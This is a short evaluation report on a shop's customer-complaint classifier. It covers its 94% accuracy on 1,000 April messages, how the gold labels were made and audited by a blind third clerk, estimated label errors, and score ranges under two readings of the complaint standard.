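> In May 2026 the shop tested its complaint classifier on 1,000 messages, drawn at random from those that customers sent in April. The classifier's answers matched the gold labels on 940 of them (94.0%). The labels follow version 2 of the shop's complaint standard, dated 1 March 2026. Two clerks labelled every message separately, and the customer service manager ruled where they differed. A third clerk re-read all 60 messages on which the classifier and the label disagreed, and a random 200 of the 940 on which they agreed. She saw the messages in random order and did not know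 the labels, the classifier's answers or which group a message came from. She trained with the other two clerks, so she may share some of their habits. From her re-read, the shop estimates that 4.3% of the labels are wrong and that a further 4.3% of the messages are arguable under version 2. The classifier's score is 95.1% (95% interval 93.2–96.9%) if any expression of dissatisfaction makes a message a complaint, and 92.7% (90.3–95.1%) if the customer has to be dissatisfied overall. The score is 91.7% if every arguable answer counts as wrong and 96.0% if every one counts as correct. The intervals allow for the choice of the 200 messages, but not for the third clerk's mistakes or for differences between April's messages and later ones. The shop has kept the classifier's answers and will rescore them before comparing this classifier with one tested under a later version of the standard.
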